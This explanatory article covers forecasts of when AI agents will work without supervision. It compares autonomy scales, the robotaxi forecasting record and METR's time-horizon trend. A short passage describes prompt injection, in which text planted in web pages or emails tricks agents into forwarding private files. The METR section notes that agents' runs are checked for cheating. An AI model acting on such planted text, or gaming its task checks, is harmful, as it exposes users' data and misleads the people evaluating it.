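# Forecasts of when AI agents will work without supervision, and how they have fared

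## What is being forecast when someone predicts more autonomous AI agents?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent asked to fix a bug in a shop's checkout page opens the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps dozens of times, before returning a result. Definitions vary. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its AI products, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) includes any compound software system that contains an AI model and acts within some environment.

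An agent works without supervision when its results take effect without a person approving its steps, watching the run, or checking the result each time. Supervision was still the norm at the start of 2026. Anthropic found signs of a human in the loop for 73% of the tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) that it sampled from its public API. Companies, researchers, industry analysts and prediction markets have forecast when that will change. Their forecasts are hard to compare because "more autonomous" can mean that agents will manage harder jobs, that employers will stop requiring human approval, or just that people will get used to not checking.

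### Three scales of autonomy

Engineers were ranking degrees of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. The best-known scale is for cars. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from an engineers' standards body, defines six levels, and NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator, describes them in plain language. At level 0 the car offers warnings and momentary help such as emergency braking. At level 1 it handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 both, but the driver remains fully responsible and has to keep watching. At level 3 the system drives, and a person must be available to take over when prompted. At level 4 nobody needs to drive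 within limited service areas, and at level 5 nobody needs to drive on any road in any conditions.

SAE assigns a level to the feature in use, so one car can pass through several levels on a single trip. The level also depends on the role the designers expect the human to play, regardless of what the human does. In SAE's example, a driver who switches on adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road is still the driver, and the car is still at level 1. A level therefore indicates who is responsible by design, but is poor evidence of whether anyone is paying attention.

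Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington built a five-level scale for AI agents, naming each level after the role left to the user. They illustrate it with an imaginary agent that has the same model and tools at every level and is always asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

1. Operator. The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report on request.
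2. Collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. The user can take over any part at any moment.
3. Consultant. The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can comment and request changes but may have no way to take direct control.
4. Approver. The agent comes back only when something blocks it or when an action needs a signature, for instance at a login page.
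5. Observer. The agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The model and tools never change in this example, so something else must set the level of autonomy, and the paper argues that developers choose it. They can keep a very capable agent at a low level by making it ask before every action. They can also let a weak agent run unattended if the job is simple enough. For example, an agent with only a calculator might process sums in the background all day.

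Level 5 is stricter than it sounds, because the agent gives the user no way to provide input. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five roles unchanged, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, also lists them. The compendium repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Under the level 5 definition, this could remain true however good the models become, as long as developers keep building agents that users can interrupt and correct.

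OpenAI has a third scale, which its leaders showed to staff at a company meeting in July 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the five stages: chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which aid invention; and organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization. According to Quartz, AI at the third stage can act on a user's behalf for "several days", and OpenAI's executives placed the company at the first stage in 2024, close to the second.

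OpenAI's stages rank what a system can do, and their definitions mention people only as beneficiaries. The other two scales divide responsibility between a system and a person. The shared numbering hides this difference, because "Level 3" can refer to a car that drives until it signals its driver to take over, an agent that consults its user about the plan, or a model that can keep working for days.

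### Ability, permission and use

Three separate quantities underlie the confusion of scales: ability, permission and use. Ability is what an agent would complete, at a stated success rate, if people left it alone. Permission is what the developer, the customer's organization or the law allows it to do without a person's approval. Use is what people actually delegate to it and how closely they watch. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, is a convenient example because there are published figures on all three.

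As a measure of ability, Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours. This means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a human that long. A company can raise this number overnight by switching to a better model, without changing anything else. In February 2026, Claude Code's default settings required the user to approve each action manually. This was still the default in early August, when Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5 and recommended it for long-running work.

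Then, in August 2026, Claude Code began to require less human approval by default, though the models had not improved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones, so the user doesn't have to approve each step. Enterprise customers, and those who reach the model through the programming interface, had to opt in at first. For a time, whether the same model needed a person's approval at each step by default depended on the customer's plan. Supervision had already varied by employer. The programmer Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told him in July that almost everyone there used auto mode.

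Use can change even when the model and the default stay the same. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Some of that increase may be selection, because people who reach 750 sessions probably liked delegating from the start. (A user's choice of automatic approval could also be classed as permission, but it counts as use here because the product offered the option to everyone.) Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers, which suggests that instead of approving actions in advance, they stepped in when something went wrong.

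Even users who kept manual approval may have been supervising less than their settings implied. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suspects that many click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't confirm this, since most prompts probably concern harmless routine commands that users should approve. But a user who approves everything unread, like SAE's driver with eyes off the road, is not providing the supervision the system was designed to have.

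The three often move together. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The link was looser outside the company. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, though one would expect jumps at each model release if ability alone drove it. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The smooth growth is only suggestive evidence, because the user base and the product were changing in the same months.

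Feng and colleagues propose a test that could measure the overhang more directly. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it misses a fixed success threshold, a user can approve or reject its actions; if it still misses, the user can give advice, and so on up to full involvement. The least help the agent needs to reach the threshold determines its level. This is in slight tension with their thesis that developers choose the level, since the test measures ability, by how much supervision the agent needs. The test is still useful because it could identify agents that get more supervision than they need, such as one that has a collaborator but needs only an approver.

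Forecasting permission or use from a trend in ability requires a further assumption about how people will respond. A change in permission also does not by itself show whether work is unsupervised. If Claude Code writes a program in auto mode and a colleague reads the code before it goes live, the work is still supervised, but the checking happens on the result instead of the steps.

### What makes a forecast scorable

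In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change what companies produce. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* quotes the sentence, but also paraphrases it as a prediction that agents *will* join the workforce by 2025. Fortune (2025) kept the "may". The difference matters because saying that something may happen rules nothing out. The date is the only part of Altman's claim that can be checked, since "join the workforce" is also vague and could mean either that a company buys a subscription or that it leaves a post unfilled because an agent does the job.

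A scorable forecast has a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is a rule set in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. One scorable version of Altman's claim would give a 70% probability that, by December 31, 2025, AI agents at one or more S&P 500 companies will close at least a tenth of customer-service cases with no person checking each case. The company's annual filing for that year would decide whether the forecast came true.

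That version concerns use. One about ability might require an agent to complete 80% of the tasks in a named test, each of which takes an expert a full day. One about permission might require a named bank to let its agent issue refunds without a human signature. All three are fair readings of "join the workforce", and any one could be true while the others are still false. OpenAI's "agents" stage is ambiguous in the same way, since it refers to "several days" of action without specifying a success rate or whether anyone checks the result.

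A precisely worded forecast can resolve the wrong way for anyone who cares about the broader claim. A company might word its filing to impress investors, or agents might transform some other department and leave customer service unchanged. Forecasters accept this risk because otherwise they would have to argue about what the words mean after the outcome is known, when everybody has a stake in the answer.

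Many AI forecasts are given as a single date, which can stand for quite different beliefs. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives some milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years and "never". The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median, the year when the cumulative probability reaches one half, is 2029 (25 + 15 + 12 = 52). The forecaster could honestly give a journalist either year, but not an average date, because some of the probability is on "never". The forecaster also thinks there is a 75% chance that the milestone won't arrive in 2027, so its failure to arrive that year wouldn't refute the forecast.

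A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Only a long run of forecasts can show this. But if three in ten milestones for AI agents arrive on schedule, someone who knows this can answer 30% to every question and be perfectly calibrated without indicating which milestones will arrive on time.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, rewards forecasters for being well calibrated and for committing themselves. In its usual form for yes-or-no questions it is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The customer-service forecast at 70% would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it came true and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it did not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

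Because the score squares each error, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% and reports it expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

A single Brier score shows very little, since a sensible 70% forecast fails three times in ten. Scores become informative over many questions, or when several people answer the same one. A forecast with no probability, such as Altman's, has no Brier score. Anyone grading it has to pick a criterion after the fact and check whether the event came before the date. They should state the criterion, because a generous or harsh choice can decide the grade.

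## How wrong were the forecasts of driverless cars, and why?

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for AI agents. In both cases, companies have named dates by which people could stop supervising the machine, and most of the dates for cars have passed. Robotaxis, or taxis with no driver on board, arrived in some American cities, but years late.

### What companies promised

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the best-known promises about driverless cars. *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a May 2019 blog post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, repeats four of them from an article in The Ringer. Two recent ones appear in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on Tesla's shareholder meeting of December 3, 2026. Ford and General Motors also set targets.

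| When | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk: Teslas will have "complete autonomy" by 2017, with regulatory approval a year later | Neither happened on time |
| 2016 | Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | No Tesla had done so by May 2019 |
| August 2016 | Ford: a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals, in high volume, by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was building the driving system, in 2022 |
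| 2017 | Musk: owners will be able to sleep in their moving Teslas in about two years | Drivers still had to watch the road in 2019 |
| November 2017 | GM: robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise opened in San Francisco later than that, and GM disbanded it in December 2024 |
| April 2019 | Musk: a million Teslas that nobody needs to watch, by 2020 | Tesla had no driverless taxis at the end of 2020 |
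| October 2025 | Musk: 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | By November the goal was to double a fleet of about 30 |
| January 2026 | Musk: Europe and China will approve Tesla's driving software in February | In December Musk hoped for both approvals that month |

Musk's 2019 promise is hard to grade. It was about cars with self-driving hardware, reliable enough that "no one needs to pay attention", but on Twitter it became a million taxis. Brooks proposed counting the Tesla taxis that, on December 31, 2020, drove ordinary streets with no safety driver and took paying members of the public where they asked to go. He correctly forecast zero. By December 2026, 1.7 million people were paying for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software, according to 刘. But the version Tesla announced for China in May has "Supervised" in its name and requires a driver to keep watching.

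Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, once hoped that his son would never need a driver's license because driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020. By 2019 Urmson was running a start-up, Aurora, and expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly, "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks took this as a sobering reality check, but a reader replied with other interviews from about the same time, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and tens of thousands of vehicles on the road. These statements are compatible because the longer forecast covers the whole phase-in and the others cover its early stages. The small deployments came on time, but the tens of thousands of vehicles did not. Waymo, the Google offshoot that became the largest American operator, had about 1,500 cars in May 2025.

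Brooks also keeps a chart, dating from 2017, of 20 forecasts by senior executives. Eighteen had deadlines up to 2025, and in January 2026 he counted all of them as still unfulfilled.

### A skeptic's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published his own dated predictions and promised to review them every New Year until 2050. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, explains that he was reacting to hype, which had people fearing, for example, that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. Most of his predictions give a year before which something will not happen. Five of them concern taxis:

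- A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day: not before 2021.
- Such services in 10 major US cities, using cars that people also drive at other times: not before 2025.
- Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities: not before 2028.
- A driverless taxi service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere, even if only within a restricted area: not before 2032.
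- Driverless taxi services on all streets in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York: not before 2035.

The ten-city prediction held. On a lenient reading that ignores the clause about dual use, Waymo had five cities at the start of 2026 and passed ten later that year. The 50-city prediction looks likely to hold too, because Waymo had 14 cities in September 2026 and would need dozens more by the end of 2027 to prove it wrong.

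The 2032 prediction looks at least partly wrong. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted, eight years early. He didn't count this as a miss, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, and he has a scoring category for such cases, "hemming and hawing". He has a point, since in 2018 most people took "driverless" to mean that no human would be involved. But his original comment described the service as what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do, and a passenger in San Francisco now gets roughly that with nobody in the front seat. I would call the prediction half right, though that is generous and a stricter grader would mark it wrong.

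"Not before" forecasts are also easier to get right than they seem, because they fail only if the event comes early. Brooks chose years close enough to be useful, and he thinks he was a little too optimistic overall. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and in 2025 their share was still around 8%.

### Where robotaxis stood in late 2026

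Waymo opened to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company keeps its fleet size private, but Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*), about twice Brooks's estimate for August 2025. In late October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

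The best public figures come from California, where operators report to a state commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. That is 50% more than a year earlier, but only about 8% above the weekly peak in April. Waymo had halted freeway driving for more than two months and resumed it at the end of July. Its cars drove nearly half of their California miles in the third quarter without a passenger. Waymo reported 201 collisions that quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. California counts any contact, however minor, so this rate can't be compared directly with police reports of human crashes.

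Tesla is further behind, though it moved quickly in 2026. At the start of the year, paying passengers in Austin still rode with a Tesla employee in the front seat. By August 20, the Austin fleet appeared to be running without these employees (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In December the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, and the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas. Musk told shareholders that Tesla staff move stuck vehicles remotely (Modern Robotics, 2026, *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*).

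Tesla's mileage is harder to establish. The company reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) and one million in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On December 2 it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, which may include supervised driving, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. If they don't, the fleet drove nine million unsupervised miles in 90 days, or 100,000 a day. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队里程破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026) puts the fleet at just over 1,000 cars, so each would have averaged about 100 miles a day. A busy taxi can do that, but nearly the whole fleet would have had to run unsupervised all fall.

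### Who was wrong?

Executives' forecasts of driverless cars were wrong, but it is less clear whether experts' forecasts were. The best evidence comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who lost money betting on the question. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that the public would be able to use self-driving ride services in 10 US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, because almost everyone he talked to disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. By the deadline, perhaps only one city, Phoenix, clearly qualified.

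Christiano recalls that most people he spoke to in technology and academia in those years thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. His account contradicts the usual story that the entire field was carried away by hype. He attributes the impression of wild optimism to vague headlines, Musk, and the high valuations of self-driving companies. Investors can reasonably value a company highly even if they think it will probably fail. If a company has a 10% chance of winning a market worth $500 billion, paying $50 billion for it is reasonable, even though the price will look foolish in hindsight nine times out of ten.

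Christiano's sample was informal and leaned toward skeptics, because they are the people who take the other side of a bet. Brooks's chart leans toward optimists, because an executive who expects driverless cars in 2040 rarely makes the news. Still, Christiano's contacts had money at stake and no product to sell, so their opinions are better evidence than the chart of what informed people believed.

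Christiano's 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, where lower is better, while a forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01. He now thinks he should have said 30–40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. One outcome can't show whether he is right, but the later record gives him some support, because Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, so what he had forecast within seven years took about ten. In July 2023 he gave a new median of roughly two and a half years for ten of the 50 largest US cities, or the start of 2026. Waymo reached that number by September 2026 at the latest.

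### Why it took so long

Most driving is easy, and the difficulty comes from unusual situations. Brooks describes a Waymo that met a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out past it on his steep San Francisco street in November 2025. The car kept trying to squeeze by, and Brooks walked toward it three times to make it back up. A human driver would have seen that the truck was not going to move, and turned around. Each such situation is rare, but a new one occurs somewhere in a city every day.

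Companies coped by hiring people to help the cars remotely. When a Waymo car's software is uncertain, it can contact a person, who looks at the car's camera images and tells it what to do. Waymo appears to be at SAE level 4, but Brooks thinks it falls somewhat short because of this help. On Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents, the remote worker resembles an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it can't proceed.

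California's figures suggest that the cars stop for remote assistance about once every 200 miles. Hubbard reports 161,824 such stops in the third quarter, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that people believed the cars needed help much more often, every few miles. The average passenger trip is 4.25 miles, so about one ride in fifty would include a remote-assistance stop, if stops are as common with passengers as without. The count may miss questions that staff answer while the car keeps moving.

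But remote staff have to be able to keep up even on the worst day. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but as a precaution they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many cars sent requests at the same time that staff couldn't answer them fast enough. Cars waiting for an answer blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service.

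### The cost of proving safety

A company that believes its car is safe still has to convince other people. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving this would take. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the chance of driving a mile without one is R = 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ.

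Suppose a car is exactly as dangerous as a human driver. A clean record is convincing only if such a car would be unlikely to produce it by luck. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Human drivers would cause three deaths on average over about 275 million miles, and the chance that they would cause none is about 5%. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

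A single death during testing greatly increases the number of miles required. Kalra and Paddock find that measuring a death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Less serious harms take fewer miles to test because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles are enough to show that a car's injury rate is no higher.

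The formula helps readers judge company announcements. Waymo has driven over 200 million miles autonomously, according to Kothari. Even if no one had died, that distance would give only 89% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Tesla's 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" provided almost no evidence of safety, since an average human driver would cover that distance without a reported injury about 75% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the human rate covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles.

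Regulators therefore had to allow the cars onto the road before anyone could prove them safe, or wait indefinitely. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), imperfect cars might improve faster on the road and save more lives in the long run, but a backlash after a crash could stop the industry. Cruise alone came close to demonstrating the second possibility. In 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged the person for tens of feet. Cruise was not forthcoming about its safety problems, and GM suspended the service that year.

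Even when the cars work, robotaxi services expand slowly, because each city needs cars, depots, staff and local testing. In Dallas, Waymo admitted people from a waiting list in February and everyone in August, but had not yet begun driverless freeway tests, according to the August entry in its company blog, *From the road* (2026). The process may be getting faster. San Diego and Tampa went from first riders to open access in about six weeks, according to the blog's October entry.

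### Do the same causes hold back AI agents?

Agents also meet unusual situations. One that handles refunds will eventually deal with a customer who has died, or two accounts under one name. But an agent can usually pause, test its work, discard it and start again, whereas a car in traffic has to act within moments, and even stopping can block an ambulance. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time will succeed at least once in three independent attempts 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³ = 0.973), and a reliable test can identify the success. Retrying helps far less if the agent misreads the request in the same way each time, or if no good test exists.

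Agents can also work on copies. A coding agent can edit a duplicate of a program, and nothing reaches customers until a person or an automated check accepts the change, so many mistakes are easy to reverse. But an agent that sends emails, makes payments or handles passwords can make mistakes that are hard to undo, as a driverless car can.

Proving reliability should be easier for agents than for cars, at least where checking is automatic. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, about 3,000 tasks in a row without a serious mistake would show with 95% confidence that an agent's rate of serious mistakes is below one in 1,000. Hundreds of copies of the agent could run those tasks in parallel without risking anyone's life. But if a person needs ten minutes to check each result, the test takes 500 hours of human work. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 500,000 hours. The developer may also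 replace the model before the checking is finished, and the old model's record is then only indirect evidence about the new one.

The formula also assumes that failures happen by chance. An agent that reads web pages and emails can encounter text that somebody wrote to trick it into, say, forwarding private files. An attacker can search for wording that works and reuse it, so thousands of clean runs on ordinary tasks are weak evidence that an agent is safe from attack. Robotaxis face attackers too. Protesters in San Francisco found that a traffic cone on the hood would stop one, but an attacker has to walk up to each car.

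Agents differ from driverless cars most in how quickly they can be distributed. A company can give a new agent to all its customers in one day, with no depots to build. Anthropic's August change to Claude Code's default reached three plans at once. But a cautious bank may take as long to approve an agent as a cautious city takes to approve driverless cars. Rapid distribution would also spread faults quickly, and thousands of agents could request human help at once, as the cars did in the power cut.

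The gap between "pretty good" and "good enough" is a good argument for expecting agents to be as late as cars. Christiano, who is not a pessimist about AI, says he underestimated this gap for cars because it is much larger than benchmark results suggest to an outsider. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, makes a related argument about how much effort each further improvement in reliability takes. Demonstrations of driverless cars did not reveal the gap because they mostly showed ordinary driving, and demonstrations of agents have the same weakness.

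Christiano replies that driving is an unusual job. Drivers make snap decisions that nobody can check before they take effect, and the hardest part is avoiding disaster in rare moments. Software engineers can think, write tests and review their code. Human drivers also set an exceptionally high standard, with about one death per 92 million miles, while most office workers make mistakes every week and their employers have procedures for catching them. An agent can therefore be useful without supervision at a level of reliability that would be unacceptable in a car.

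This second argument is the stronger one when errors do little harm and checks are automatic, but it is much weaker when an agent can move money or delete records. The record of driverless-car forecasts is a good reason to distrust executives' dates for both kinds of work, but a poor guide to how long the delay will be. The delay could be short for work on a well-tested program and as long as the robotaxis' for an agent with access to a company's bank account.

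## How is the growth in task length extrapolated, and has the trend held?

Many forecasts of what AI agents will be able to do start from a chart by the nonprofit METR. It plots each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, against the model's release date. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR expected it to double every seven months. METR later estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, and by November 2026 the longest was about 40 hours. Growth has stayed roughly exponential, as METR expected, but much faster than the original trend line.

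### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method with about 170 tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, has 228. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result.

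Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, are then timed doing the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one engineer succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours (√(1 × 4) = 2), compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. Some tasks have no usable human times, so METR uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own quality checks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 29% of tasks in this group.

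Next, the agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. Staff check the runs for cheating and mark each one as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, which METR (2026) sets out in a post on its modelling assumptions. In a slightly rearranged form it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure picks the h and β that make the agent's actual results most likely. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is roughly the pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours. An agent with a "12-hour horizon" may therefore need tasks a tenth as long before it succeeds four times in five.

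Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use the release dates to estimate the horizons. The method therefore does not force the points onto a line, and the exponential growth is a real finding about these tasks.

### What a horizon is not

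A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours, not to how long an agent can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 45-minute stretches of uninterrupted work that Anthropic saw in Claude Code measure how long the agent ran, so they can't be compared with a horizon.

A time horizon doesn't measure the share of jobs that agents can do, either. METR timed people who were new to each problem, so a five-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer five hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that no program can score, and METR finds that agents do worse on such work.

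Horizons also vary greatly by field. In a list of limitations that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original paper's main authors reported that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

Even within software, a 50% horizon doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of completing every task of that length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its horizon at the time. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails, but an employer who learned which tasks those were could safely delegate more than the 50% figure suggests.

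### How fast horizons have grown

The table gives METR's estimates for some well-known models. The first five rows date from METR's release of Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the figures for late 2025 are probably somewhat high. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported the interval for Opus 4.6 after the correction, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

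| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
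| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure | 5 to 40 hours |

METR has published three main estimates of the doubling time. The March 2025 estimate was about seven months, for models going back to 2019. The January 2026 estimate was 131 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put it at 3.6 months across METR's old and new task suites, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, compared with about 7 at 131 days and 10 at 3.6 months.

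The first two numbers, seven months and 131 days, cover different periods, so the difference between them is not a measured speed-up. When METR joined its new estimates to the old ones for the earliest models, the doubling time for the full period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. The new tasks themselves also made the trend steeper, because they lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

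Some of the speed-up is real, though, because it also appears on the old tasks. Horizons on those tasks doubled every 109 days from 2024 on, far faster than the long-run rate.

A simpler check is to extend the original trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. At one doubling every seven months, the best horizon should have doubled three times by November 2026, to eight hours. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's November update, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon was five times as long as the trend predicted, and horizons had doubled about every four months.

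METR originally extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, in 2030. At the latest rate, they would reach it in the summer of 2027.

### Extrapolating to 200 hours

The arithmetic behind these dates is short. If the horizon is H0 today and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

and the time needed to reach some longer horizon H is D × log₂(H/H0).

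Growing from a horizon of 40 hours to one of 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, takes log₂(5) = 2.32 doublings. At the November doubling time of 3.6 months, that would take 8.4 months. It would take 4.9 months at the low end of METR's interval (a doubling time of 2.1 months) and 11.4 months at the high end (4.9 months). Counting from the update's publication on November 20, 2026, the horizon would reach 200 hours around the start of August 2027, with a range from mid-April to around the start of November. Kinniment and colleagues' own naive date, which assumes the trend continues without examining why it should, is July 2027.

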